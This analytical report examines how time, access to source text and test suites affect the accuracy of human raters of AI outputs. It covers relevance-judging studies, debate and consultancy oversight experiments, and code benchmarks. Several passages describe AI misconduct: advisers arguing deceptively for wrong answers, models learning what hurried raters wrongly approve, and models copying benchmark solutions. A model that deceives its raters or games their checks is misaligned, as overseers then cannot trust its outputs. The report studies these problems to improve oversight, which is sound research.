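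The documents came from TREC, a workshop whose assessors had already judged them. Six graduate students in information studies had later judged some of them again, on a four-level scale from "not relevant" to "highly relevant". Maddalena used Cohen's kappa to measure how well the workers agreed with these earlier judgments. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

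In the first experiment, workers in the United States and India judged 40 documents without a time limit. The typical judgement took about 13 seconds, and three-quarters of them took less than 28 seconds. Majority votes of five workers agreed with the graduate students' judgements at a kappa of 0.50 for the workers in the United States and 0.47 for those in India.

Maddalena then repeated the task with the same documents, which disappeared after 15 or 30 seconds, though workers could answer sooner. Kappa was 0.49 in the United States and 0.50 in India at 15 seconds, and 0.47 and 0.48 at 30 seconds. These differences are tiny, though Maddalena interprets the results as evidence that time limits help. They do suggest that the 15-second limit did no harm.

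In the last experiment, each document stayed on the screen for a fixed time, and workers could not move on early. Maddalena kept the total viewing time at 150 seconds per document, so a shorter display meant that more workers voted on each one.

| Seconds on screen | People voting | Kappa, US workers | Kappa, Indian workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| 7.9 | 19 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 15 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
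| 13.7 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| 16.7 | 9 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| 21.5 | 7 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 25 | 6 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 30 | 5 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 37.5 | 4 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.49 |

Most of the improvement in Maddalena's thesis comes from this experiment. With five votes per document, as in the first experiment, US workers reached 0.61 at 30 seconds, compared with 0.50 when they had no limit. But most workers had spent less than 28 seconds when they had no limit, so the compulsory 30 seconds gave most of them more time with the document and cut off only a slower minority. The improvement could therefore be evidence for slower judgement as much as for time limits.

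The peak's location is also uncertain. Among US workers, kappa fell from 0.60 at 21.5 seconds to 0.54 at 25 seconds and then rose to 0.61 at 30 seconds, which looks more like noise than a smooth effect of time. The number of voters also changes from row to row. Maddalena reports that the advantage of 25 to 30 seconds is statistically significant. When three people voted at every length, agreement rose until about 30 seconds and then levelled off or dipped slightly.

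Very short limits did reduce quality. In another experiment, workers saw documents for 30, 15, 7 and finally 3 seconds, and agreement was lowest at 3 seconds in both countries (0.39 and 0.35). Agreement was highest at 15 seconds (0.52 and 0.43), perhaps because workers always saw the 30-second documents first, when they were still learning the task.

### Fewer false approvals, or stricter raters

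*The Effects of Time Constraints and Document Excerpts on Relevance Assessing Behavior* (Rahbariasl, 2018) reports a more controlled experiment on the same kind of judgement, run at the University of Waterloo. The 48 participants, nearly all students, each judged 120 documents, half of them relevant. Each participant worked under all three time limits (15, 30 and 60 seconds per document), in a balanced order.

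Accuracy was 70%, 70% and 72%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But these averages combine two changes in opposite directions. The table gives the false positive rate and sensitivity, counting relevant documents as correct, and the time participants took.

| Limit | Average time taken | Accuracy | False positive rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 9.0 seconds | 70% | 30% | 68% |
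| 30 seconds | 12.3 seconds | 70% | 26% | 64% |
| 60 seconds | 17.0 seconds | 72% | 23% | 64% |

The false positive rate fell by almost a quarter, a drop too large and consistent to be due to chance. This matters for ratings of AI outputs because developers worry most about wrong answers that raters approve. A study that reported only accuracy would have missed this drop.

However, participants who had more time also approved slightly fewer of the relevant documents, which raises the question of whether they were better at telling the documents apart or merely stricter. Rahbariasl uses two measures from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that separates these possibilities:

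ability to discriminate = z(sensitivity) − z(false positive rate)

criterion = ½ × [z(sensitivity) + z(false positive rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A rater who approves less of everything lowers both terms, which lowers the criterion but may not change how well the rater discriminates. A rater who rejects more irrelevant documents while still approving as many relevant ones increases the difference between the terms.

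With more time, average ability to discriminate rose from 1.12 to 1.29, though the evidence for this was weak (p = 0.08). There was strong evidence that the criterion fell, from −0.03 to −0.20 (p = 0.0006). Participants approved fewer documents of both kinds, so they had become stricter, although Rahbariasl describes the fall as greater leniency. The drop in false positives may therefore come more from this strictness than from better judgement. If slow reviewers reject more answers than quick raters, that may also be mostly because they are stricter.

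Participants also took an average of only 17 seconds under the 60-second limit. They overran it in 2% of judgements, compared with about 18% under the 15-second limit. Raising the limit from one minute to ten would probably have changed very little, because participants rarely ran out of time.

Rahbariasl also tried to save raters' time by showing them a single paragraph, chosen by a program, instead of the full document for half of their judgements. With the paragraph, they were right 72% of the time at 15 seconds, the same as with the full document at 60 seconds. This fits the trouble QuALITY workers had finding the right part of a text. But the program had learned from the same official verdicts that Rahbariasl used to score the participants, and a program without those verdicts might choose worse paragraphs.

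### Pathologists with and without a time limit

The judgements in the QuALITY and relevance experiments can be compared only with those of other readers, but the medical competition CAMELYON16 had an independent reference. It ran from November 2015 to November 2016 and compared computer programs with pathologists at finding cancer in the lymph nodes of breast cancer patients. According to *Emerging Technologies for Real‐Time Intraoperative Margin Assessment in Future Breast‐Conserving Surgery*, the test used 129 digital slides, 49 of which contained cancer. Readers rated each slide on a five-step scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely tumour", much like the confidence scale that Wen and colleagues gave their raters.

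Eleven pathologists worked under a time limit and one had no limit. The organisers scored all twelve against a separate laboratory reference, so the untimed pathologist's verdicts could also be marked wrong.

The usual score for this kind of task is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a reader gives a randomly chosen cancerous slide a higher suspicion rating than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The pathologists under the time limit had an average AUC of 0.810, according to both *Emerging Technologies for Real‐Time Intraoperative Margin Assessment in Future Breast‐Conserving Surgery* and *Value of Artificial Intelligence in Evaluating Lymph Node Metastases*. The two reviews give different figures for the result without a time limit, 0.966 in the first and 0.943 in the second. Both figures are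 much higher than 0.810, and both exceed the best score of any pathologist under the time limit, 0.884.

Only one pathologist in that comparison worked without a time limit. The scores of the time-limited pathologists ranged from 0.738 to 0.884, a spread of almost 15 points, about as large as the apparent gain from extra time. The pathologist without a time limit may have been exceptionally good, and would perhaps have scored highest under the limit too.

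Even so, the result makes it less likely that a slow verdict is merely a different opinion, because here the laboratory determined which slides contained cancer, and the unhurried reader came much closer to its answer. Extra time should also help more with reading slides than with judging relevance. A reader can often tell from a headline and a paragraph that an article is about railway accidents, the easiest of Rahbariasl's topics. A pathologist who wants to call a slide healthy has to search all of it for small clusters of cancer cells, because any unexamined part could contain one.

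Checking AI outputs is often like the pathologist's task. A careful rater must check all ten factual claims in an answer before approving it, but can reject it after finding one false claim. If raters approve answers in which they haven't had time to find an error, a short time limit should therefore produce more false approvals than false rejections. Rahbariasl's participants showed this pattern, with more false positives under the 15-second limit.

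### Half an hour without the expertise

More time has little effect when the rater can't understand the evidence. GPQA contains 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote so that a web search would not reveal the answer. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), highly skilled people from outside the field spent more than 30 minutes per question on average, with unrestricted web access, and got 34% right. People who held or were pursuing a doctorate in the field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting mistakes they identified in hindsight.

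Each question has four options, so random guessing would score 25% on average. Assuming people who didn't know an answer chose at random, the non-specialists knew only about 12% of the answers (0.12 + 0.25 × 0.88 = 0.34), while the specialists knew about 53%. Half an hour with web access raised the non-specialists' score nine points above guessing, and expertise added another 31 points.

These non-specialists had much more time than the hurried QuALITY workers, yet they scored 14 points lower. The scores aren't directly comparable, because the questions differ so much, but they show that time spent is a poor measure of how well someone can judge. A reader who doesn't know a chemical term can look it up, but may then need to look up the words in its definition, and half an hour isn't long enough to learn organic chemistry.

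As with QuALITY, the size of this gap is partly due to how the questions were written. The specialists were trying to write questions that searching wouldn't solve, so non-specialists would probably be less far behind on other scientific questions. Researchers now often use a harder subset called GPQA Diamond, which contains 198 questions that two specialists answered correctly and most of the non-specialists got wrong. This subset is useful for testing language models, but comparing the two groups on it would greatly exaggerate the value of expertise, because the questions were selected by how each group answered them.

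GPQA also does not show how the non-specialists would have scored in three minutes. If they would have scored near 25%, the longer session improved their accuracy, but not enough to make them useful as raters. A developer who needs correct verdicts on questions like these would have to hire specialists, because giving its existing raters more time would cost more and still produce mostly wrong verdicts.

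### Recorded hours and scores

Records of how long people took can appear to show almost any relationship between time and quality, and *FinanceComplexQA* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a good example. It introduces a test of 2,026 questions about long documents such as company reports and government fiscal bulletins. Six groups of participants each reviewed 50 question-and-answer pairs, and the paper reports each group's time and a score for correctness and completeness. The text describes the times as averages, but the table caption calls them totals. Totals are far more plausible, because the longest time would otherwise be nine and a half hours per question. Dividing by 50 gives the time per item.

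| Language and material | Minutes per item | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese, investment strategy | 2.0 | 75 |
| Chinese, mixed documents | 3.0 | 2 |
| Chinese, company reports | 3.2 | 76 |
| English, mixed documents | 4.1 | 78 |
| English, government fiscal bulletins | 10.1 | 0 |
| English, investment strategy | 11.3 | 92 |

Time and score appear unrelated across the six groups, since the slowest group had the highest score and the second-slowest scored zero. Without the two groups that scored almost nothing, scores rise steadily with time, from 75 at two minutes to 92 at eleven. Neither pattern shows what would happen if one group had more time, because the groups differed in language, material and people.

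The two very low scores probably don't measure the participants' abilities. It is hard to see how a group could spend ten minutes on each of 50 items and get nothing right unless its answers somehow didn't match what the scoring required. Cheng and colleagues suggest that some subjects may need more careful reference answers or clearer tasks. More time can't correct a faulty reference standard, and counting those two groups as slow but inaccurate raters would blame them for the standard's faults.

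Maddalena's first experiment, in which workers set their own pace, has a similar problem. The judgements that agreed best with the official verdicts took about 5 to 25 seconds, and the slowest ones agreed less well. Maddalena treats judgements under 5 seconds as spam and attributes those over 30 seconds to multitasking. This may be right for many, but some workers may have taken longer because the document was difficult. In Rahbariasl's study, by contrast, participants who judged faster tended to mark more irrelevant documents as relevant. The results under that study's randomly ordered time limits pointed the same way, which makes the pattern easier to trust.

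### How far extra time helps

The different results make sense given how much a rater must see to reach the right verdict. A few paragraphs are often enough to judge whether a newspaper article is relevant, so the benefit of more time mostly ran out within about 30 seconds. For a question about a 4,000-word story, the rater may need to read most of the story to find the relevant part, which takes about 15 minutes. Another ten minutes would add little for a rater who has already understood that part, or for a GPQA non-specialist who has seen it but can't understand it.

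This suggests that extra time helps most when it first lets the rater reach the deciding evidence, and much less before or after that point. Raising the limit on a QuALITY text from 45 seconds to 90 might help little with questions that depend on the whole story, even though it doubles the cost of rater time. A developer who tested only those two limits might wrongly conclude that time doesn't matter.

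The pattern is inferred from tasks that differ in many other ways, and none of these experiments assigned different time limits to people rating a language model's outputs. A developer could run such an experiment with its own raters at fairly low cost. It would need a few hundred outputs with reliable answers and three or four randomly assigned time limits, one of them long enough to read all the material. If accuracy was similarly low at every limit, the raters would probably need more expertise or information rather than more time. If they stopped well before the limit, as Rahbariasl's participants did, the developer could also require a minimum time.

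The result would apply only to outputs like the ones tested. QuALITY's writers earned more when hurried readers answered wrongly, which made their questions much harder for those readers than the simple ones Pang and colleagues added as checks. A language model trained on quick ratings has a related incentive, because it is rewarded whenever a rater approves a wrong answer. The 43-point difference in QuALITY overestimates the gap for ordinary questions, but it may better indicate what quick raters miss once a model has learned what they approve.

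## What access to the source text changes

Access to the source text does little for raters unless they also have time to use it or someone shows them which part to read. Wen and colleagues' raters had the passages but largely lacked the time to read them. Machine translation researchers have tried giving people more of the document, which made the work much slower. In other experiments, judges depended on advisers who had read a story and might be lying about it.

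### More context, more minutes

Every year the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) asks bilingual evaluators to score computer translations of news articles. In 2019 the evaluators saw one sentence and its translation at a time, and could not look ahead or go back. In 2020 they saw the whole article and its translation on one page. *On User Interfaces for Large-Scale Document-Level Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Outputs* (Grundkiewicz et al., 2021) compared the two years and found that the average time for a task of 200 sentences rose 68%, from 66 minutes to 111.

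Evaluators seem to have spent the extra time reading. They took 74% longer on documents of more than 20 sentences, but only 37% longer on those with fewer than ten. Within a document, they took 66% longer on the first three sentences, but only 20% longer on the last three. This is what one would expect if they read ahead before scoring.

WMT changed the page because earlier research had found that translators judge machine translation too kindly when they can't see errors that span several sentences. For example, a program might translate the same job title two ways, and each sentence would look fine by itself.

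It is less clear that the extra 45 minutes produced better scores. Grundkiewicz and colleagues claim higher-quality assessments in their summary, but in the analysis of annotation times they call the effect on reliability "unanswered". They measured how often two evaluators gave the same article scores within 15 points of each other on a 100-point scale, which doesn't show whether the scores were right. Chance-corrected agreement rose from 0.28 to 0.33 for whole-article scores but fell from 0.43 to 0.39 for the average of the sentence scores. The articles and translation systems also differed between the two years, so the new page may not have caused either change.

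### Excerpts with and without arguments

Someone who has already read a document can save a rater time by pointing to the relevant lines. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, using stories and questions from a draft of QuALITY. They paid 14 writers to read whole stories and argue for one of two answers to each question. The assigned answer was wrong about half the time. Each argument was at most 500 characters and came with one to three short excerpts from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer.

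The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers. All could open the story. Some saw only the story, some also saw the excerpts that the writers had picked for both answers, and some saw the story, the excerpts and the arguments. Clicking on an excerpt took the worker to its place in the story.

Workers were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the story and the excerpts. Adding the arguments didn't help, and a quarter of the workers who answered a follow-up survey said they mistrusted them. The excerpts probably helped because workers didn't have time to finish searching the story themselves. In a pilot with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds, the limit made almost no difference, which is unsurprising if workers can read only a tenth of a 5,000-word story in two minutes.

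The arguments in that experiment did not respond to each other, and a judge might need to see each side answer the other's points. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore had writers add counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They also gave judges up to five minutes for each judgement, let them abstain if unsure, and kept only the better half of the 32 people in a pilot.

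Judges who had the story and excerpts were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.1% without arguments, and right 72.8% and wrong 20.4% with them. After reading the counter-arguments, they were right 72.2% of the time. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. The researchers then changed the scoring so that answering was worthwhile only for judges who were at least 75% sure. Wrong answers fell to between 13% and 14% with or without arguments, but right answers also fell, to 63.3% without arguments and 60.6% with them.

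The judges in these experiments had the story and excerpts from both sides, so the results show only what arguments add to that material. A rater who can't see any of the source might gain much more from an argument, because it may be the only way to learn what the source contains.

### Judges who never see the story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues tested judges who could not read the source text. Two advisers read a QuALITY story and defended opposite answers to a question about it, while the judge saw only their arguments and the short quotations they chose to reveal. The software confirmed that the quotations came from the story. Irving and colleagues proposed this set-up, called debate, in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

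For comparison, the researchers used a set-up called consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser who has a 50% chance of defending the wrong answer. Consultancy resembles ordinary rating, since most raters read one model's answer and reasons without knowing whether the model is right. Michael and colleagues describe it as a worst case for RLHF because they told some advisers to argue for the wrong answer, which a real model may do less often.

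The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as advisers and judges. In each round an adviser could write 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation. A lone consultant could write twice as much, so that judges could receive the same amount of text either way. The judge stated a probability for each answer after every round and chose whether to continue. The final score was

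score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability the judge gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who stops at once with a probability of 50% scores −1, and one who is certain and right scores 0.

Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, even though the consultancies revealed more of the story (5.8%, compared with 3.5%) and ran longer (4.0 rounds on average, compared with 2.7). Dishonest consultants persuaded their judges 40% of the time. In about half of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent can quote that evidence without waiting for the judge to ask.

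The evidence for the ten-point advantage is only moderately strong (p = 0.04). Debates began in February 2023 and consultancies in June, and the participants changed in between, so the groups differed in more than the set-up. The advantage also disappeared when GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, played the advisers, with judges right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less of the story than the human advisers and repeated itself more. It was also less persuasive when it defended wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time in those cases, compared with 74% when it defended the right answer.

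### Stopping after one round

The judges had no deadline, but each extra round carried a small penalty. Michael and colleagues wanted to know how well debate works when a judge's time and attention are limited, and unlimited rounds would eventually have revealed the whole story.

The penalty for each extra round was small compared with the gain from being surer. Before the penalty, a judge whose stated probabilities are accurate can expect a score of about −0.72 when 80% sure and −0.47 when 90% sure, a difference equal to the penalty for five extra rounds. Yet in 25% of the debates that judges got wrong, they had stopped after one round, before either adviser had answered the other.

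This is only about six debates, since there were about two dozen wrong verdicts. Judges may also have stopped after one round in many debates that they got right, so the figure doesn't show how many errors another round would have prevented. Michael and colleagues suggest a compulsory second round, which would be easy to try. A developer who gives raters more time or better access could face the same problem, because raters who feel sure enough will stop early.

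### The judge with nothing and the reader with everything

An accuracy of 84% is hard to interpret without knowing how judges would do with no help and with the whole text. Michael and colleagues didn't run a group without help, but they recorded each judge's opinion before the advisers spoke. In 91% of debates, the judge gave each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being right, so judges usually believed they were guessing.

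*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) directly measured how well judges did without help. The advisers were copies of OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo. For each argument, the software generated 16 drafts and kept the one rated most persuasive by another copy of the model that could not see the story. Debates and consultancies lasted three rounds and at most 900 words, and a program marked which quotations matched the story. In the main test, 21 screened judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions.

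| What the judge had | Accuracy | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| The question and two answers | 60% | A later run with 24 different questions |
| One adviser, wrong half of the time | 78% | The main test |
| Two opposed advisers | 88% | The main test |
| The whole story | 89% | Other readers, tested for QuALITY |

Khan and colleagues gave the whole story only to language-model judges, which were right 92.5% of the time. They took the 89% from the new panel that Pang and colleagues used to check their gold labels. That figure is the accuracy of a majority vote of three of these readers on the harder half of a sample of 367 questions. The table therefore does not establish that a judge who reads 900 words of argument does as well as someone who reads the whole story.

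The borrowed figure of 89% could be too high or too low. A vote of three people usually beats one person, so a single reader might score lower. However, Pang and colleagues' readers chose from four answers, while Khan and colleagues' judges chose from two and faced a more carefully filtered set of questions. Khan and colleagues expect 89% to be too low for their questions, and they have some evidence for this. When they pooled several judges' verdicts on each debate and weighted them by confidence, accuracy reached 95% to 98%. People who had read the story could presumably do at least as well.

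To score language-model judges, Khan and colleagues used a formula for how much of the gap a set-up closes:

share of the gap closed = (accuracy with help − accuracy with nothing) / (accuracy with the whole text − accuracy with nothing)

With the human figures in the table, debate closes 28 points, or 97%, of the 29-point accuracy gap between judges without the story and readers with all of it. Consultancy closes 62%. If readers with the whole story were right 98% of the time, debate would close 74% of the gap and consultancy 47%. The strongest reading of the study, that debate nearly replaces access to the source, therefore depends on how accurate these judges would be with the whole story, which nobody measured.

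In Khan and colleagues' test with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, quotations alone gave the highest accuracy and arguments alone the lowest. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations. When human judges got a debate wrong, the most common cause was poor quotations from the adviser with the right answer, which contributed to 67% of those errors. This fits Parrish and colleagues' finding that excerpts helped and arguments didn't. They had some judges first answer from the excerpts alone, without the story or the arguments, but only in the pilot for their two-turn experiment, which they used to set the time limit and choose judges. None of the main experiments had human judges answer from excerpts alone, so they don't show how much of debate's advantage would remain if the advisers only quoted.

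Debate didn't make judging quick. An ordinary reader needs about four minutes to read 900 words and more than twenty to read a typical story in the study. But Khan and colleagues report over a thousand hours of judges' time for 6,476 verdicts, or more than nine minutes per verdict. That is three times the limit that Wen and colleagues' raters had for a whole passage.

A developer could save time by sending only the doubtful cases to someone who reads the whole document. In Khan and colleagues' debates without questions from the judge, judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were right. The method is less safe when judges are overconfident. In Michael and colleagues' debates, judges who were at least 95% confident were right only 88% of the time.

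### Questions chosen for the gap

Michael et al. and Khan et al. both selected QuALITY questions that most workers got wrong after 45 seconds with the text but every untimed reader got right. They also dropped questions that a reader could answer from a sentence or two of the story. For the incorrect option, they used the wrong answer that untimed readers had found most tempting.

Selecting questions that hurried readers got wrong can create an accuracy gap almost by itself. Pang and colleagues call a question hard if most of its five hurried workers got it wrong, so a majority vote of those workers scores 0% on the hard questions and 100% on the rest, whatever the questions are like. The new readers, who had the whole text and no time limit, scored as follows.

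| Questions | Majority of hurried workers | Majority of new readers with the full text |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0%, by definition | 89.1% |
| Others | 100%, by definition | 97.0% |
| All | 50.1% | 93.5% |

On the questions that aren't hard, the hurried workers appear to beat people who read the entire text. Some of them guessed right, just as some guessed wrong on the hard questions. A fresh group of hurried workers would score above 0% on the hard questions and below 100% on the others. Sorting the questions by the first group's answers doesn't distort the 43-point gap on all the questions, although the writers were still paid to write questions that hurried readers would get wrong.

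In the debate experiments, the unaided judge had no text at all, so the selection of questions affects the results less directly. It removes questions that people can answer from common sense or a quick look at the text, where access to the source helps little. The increase from 60% to 88% therefore applies to questions for which access matters unusually much. If one in five of a developer's outputs resembled these questions, and access made no difference to the rest, the 29-point gap between no access and the full text would shrink to about six points overall.

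Requiring every untimed reader to be right also removes a larger share of ambiguous questions than of clear ones. Suppose a careful reader has a 95% chance of answering a clear question correctly and a 70% chance with an ambiguous one. With three readers, 86% of the clear questions pass the filter but only 34% of the ambiguous ones. With five, 77% and 17% pass. The remaining questions are mostly ones on which untimed readers agree, so full access looks more reliable than it would on a random sample. Even so, the debaters doubted some of the recorded answers, which led Michael and colleagues to estimate that the best possible accuracy was about 92.5%.

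These filters suit research on whether a judge can find the truth, which needs questions with a settled answer. They don't suit estimates of what a developer's own raters miss, because the sample for those estimates should include outputs that a quick rater judges correctly and outputs on which two people who have read the whole source still disagree.

### Judges with opinions of their own

Raters often have opinions about the claims they check, whereas judges usually know nothing about an obscure science-fiction story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones, to judge claims about COVID-19. Experts had checked each claim against journal articles. Participants recorded a verdict, spent three rounds with one or two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had reference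 sources to cite, and then judged again.

Participants' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in 448 debates and fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, in 448 consultancies. The consultancy average changed little because accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the consultant defended the truth and fell from 61% to 37% when the consultant defended the wrong answer. The last four figures pool consultants who agreed with the participant's first verdict and those who disagreed. A rater who reads one model's well-referenced answer without checking the references is in much the same position as a participant with a consultant.

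The most recent of these experiments found lower accuracy. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 people in five experimental groups judged claims about little-known technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. There was no hidden story that contained the answer. The researchers chose the topics and participants so that about half of the judges started with a false general belief. Each person took part in one session. In the debates, copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had three turns of up to 100 words each.

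Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the main debate group, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.028), and went from 51.3% to 48.8% in the consultancy group. But the debate group started below 50%, the score expected from guessing between two answers, so a debate that only confused everyone into guessing would have produced more than half of the gain. With roughly 100 people in each group, the margin of error is about ten points, so the final 57.6% can't be confidently distinguished from guessing. In other groups that read debates, accuracy afterward ranged from 54% to 63%.

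The newer experiments support the earlier finding that two opposed advisers are safer than one, and extend it to people who start with the wrong opinion. They also suggest that 88% is a poor guide to accuracy outside a closed story. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 review, draws a similar distinction for language-model judges. It reports that debate does not significantly beat simply asking the weaker model for its answer when the advisers have no hidden information.

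In Khan and colleagues' study, each question could be answered from a single story, and a program could verify every quotation. They warn that without this check, an adviser could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is true. Raters of ordinary chatbot answers often have neither advantage, because the relevant evidence may be spread over many sources or missing altogether. When an answer rests on a single document, a developer can show raters the passages it cites, check the quotations automatically and add the best passage against the answer. Raters would need far less time than if they read the whole document, but this approach would fail whenever nobody finds the passage that matters.

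## What running the code changes

Running a program shows what it does on a given input, which a reader would otherwise have to work out from the code. A run usually takes less than a second, and the result doesn't depend on how tired or experienced the person is. Researchers who study ratings of AI-written programs therefore often use a suite of tests as their reference standard, as Wen and colleagues did for their programming task. But tests can miss the cases on which a program fails, reject correct programs over details that the task never mentioned, and leave out much of what software maintainers care about.

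### What a test observes

A test consists of an input and the output a correct program should give for it. Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list, and a tester runs it on 3, 9 and 4. If it returns 4, it is wrong, even if a reviewer thought the code was correct. If it returns 9, the tester knows only that it works on that list. A common mistake is to start the search from zero, which gives the right answer for any list containing a positive number but the wrong answer for a list of only negative numbers.

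Someone also has to decide what the right outputs are, and testers often take them from a reference program they believe is correct. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, found errors in some of the reference programs in HumanEval, a widely used collection of 164 short programming problems.

Tests also don't show how a program was written, because a copied solution passes just as an original one does. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking site Artificial Analysis dropped one coding benchmark after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

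### How many tests it takes to find a bug

If a bug shows on a share p of all inputs, and a tester draws n inputs at random, the chance that every test misses the bug is

(1 − p)^n

Three random tests will miss a bug that shows on 10% of inputs 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), while 34 random tests will miss it only about 3% of the time. Rarer bugs are much harder to catch with random tests.

| Share of inputs that show the bug | Missed by 3 tests | Missed by 34 tests | Missed by 764 tests |
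|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 3% | almost never |
| 1% | 97% | 71% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | 99.7% | 97% | 47% |

A tester needs roughly 3/p random tests for a 95% chance of catching a bug that each test triggers with probability p. That is 29 tests when p is 10% and 299 when p is 1%.

Real tests aren't drawn at random, so they can be better or worse than the formula suggests. Good testers pick awkward inputs, such as an empty list or a negative number, because programs often fail there. Liu and colleagues enlarged HumanEval from an average of 9.6 tests per problem to 764, then cut the new suite to about 16 well-chosen tests per problem and found that it worked almost as well.

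But tests that resemble each other may all miss the same bug. In one HumanEval problem, a program must return the elements that two lists share, in ascending order. ChatGPT wrote a program that sorted the shared elements correctly and then converted them to a set, which doesn't keep its order. In the original tests that Liu and colleagues print, the only shared elements are 2, 3 and 4. The usual version of Python happens to list a set of whole numbers from 0 to 7 in ascending order, so the program would have passed even a thousand tests with such small numbers. It fails when both lists are 6, 8 and 1.

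The share of inputs that show a bug is also hard to state in this example, because it depends on what people use the program for. The program is nearly always right on short lists of small numbers and often wrong on postcodes. The formula is a good guide to how quickly a small test suite loses its power to detect bugs, but it can't establish that a particular suite is adequate.

### Wrong programs that pass

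Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, measured how often programs that pass every test are wrong. From each of several collections, they took 50 problems that one of their models had apparently solved and examined one passing program for each problem by hand.

| Collection | Tests per problem | Passing programs that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 8 | 30% |
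| CodeContests, original tests | 12 | 62% |
| APPS (the part they checked) | 21 | 60% |
| CodeContests, enlarged and filtered | 204 | 4% |

Li and colleagues created the extra tests for CodeContests, their own collection of competition problems, by slightly changing existing inputs. They kept a new input only if 30 correct programs all gave the same output for it. They also dropped problems with too few tests, so the fall from 62% to 4% isn't due to the number of tests alone. Each percentage is based on 50 programs, so 4% is two programs. Another 42% of the passing programs in the improved collection gave right answers but were too slow for the competition's limits, which the tests did not detect.

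Li and colleagues call these percentages false positive rates, but they are the share of approved programs that are wrong, not the share of wrong programs that are approved. The two can differ greatly when a model makes many attempts. Suppose a model writes a million programs for a hard problem, ten of them correct, and the tests reject 99.99% of the wrong ones. About 100 wrong programs pass along with the ten correct ones, so 91% of the passing programs are wrong. Li and colleagues drew a million programs per problem for CodeContests, 10,000 for APPS and only 200 for HumanEval, which partly explains why HumanEval looks better despite having the fewest tests. The 60% figure therefore greatly overstates the risk for a rater who sees one answer from an ordinary chatbot.

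Gaps in a test suite can also change which model looks best. Liu and colleagues ran 26 models on both versions of HumanEval, and the largest drop in score ranged from 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on how many attempts each model had. Two freely available models beat ChatGPT on the enlarged tests but not on the original ones. *CodeChat-Eval* (2026), which tests how well models revise code over a conversation, still relies on the larger suite to avoid false positives.

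### Right programs that fail

The best evidence on tests that are too strict comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real software projects. Each task gives a model a problem report and the project's code from before a person fixed the problem. The model must write a patch (a change to the code) without seeing the tests used to check it. Tests written for the human fix determine whether the patch works, and older tests check whether it has broken anything else.

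A test written for one fix may require details that only that fix contains. In 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems to remove such faults, and published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 Verified problems that were reviewed again. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

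In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a specific implementation. One task about drawing diagrams from Python code had a test that loaded a function called `get_annotation`, which wasn't named in the description. A patch that solved the problem with a differently named function failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task hadn't requested. One human fix addressed three separate problems in a mathematical function, and the tests covered all three, but the task described only one. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

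The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were those its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. Faulty tests are one cause of such failures. The figure corresponds to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, if the other 362 are sound. The audit didn't check those, and a developer would expect to find overly lenient tests among problems that models usually pass. This is verification bias again, since the engineers checked only problems where o3's solutions had mostly failed the tests.

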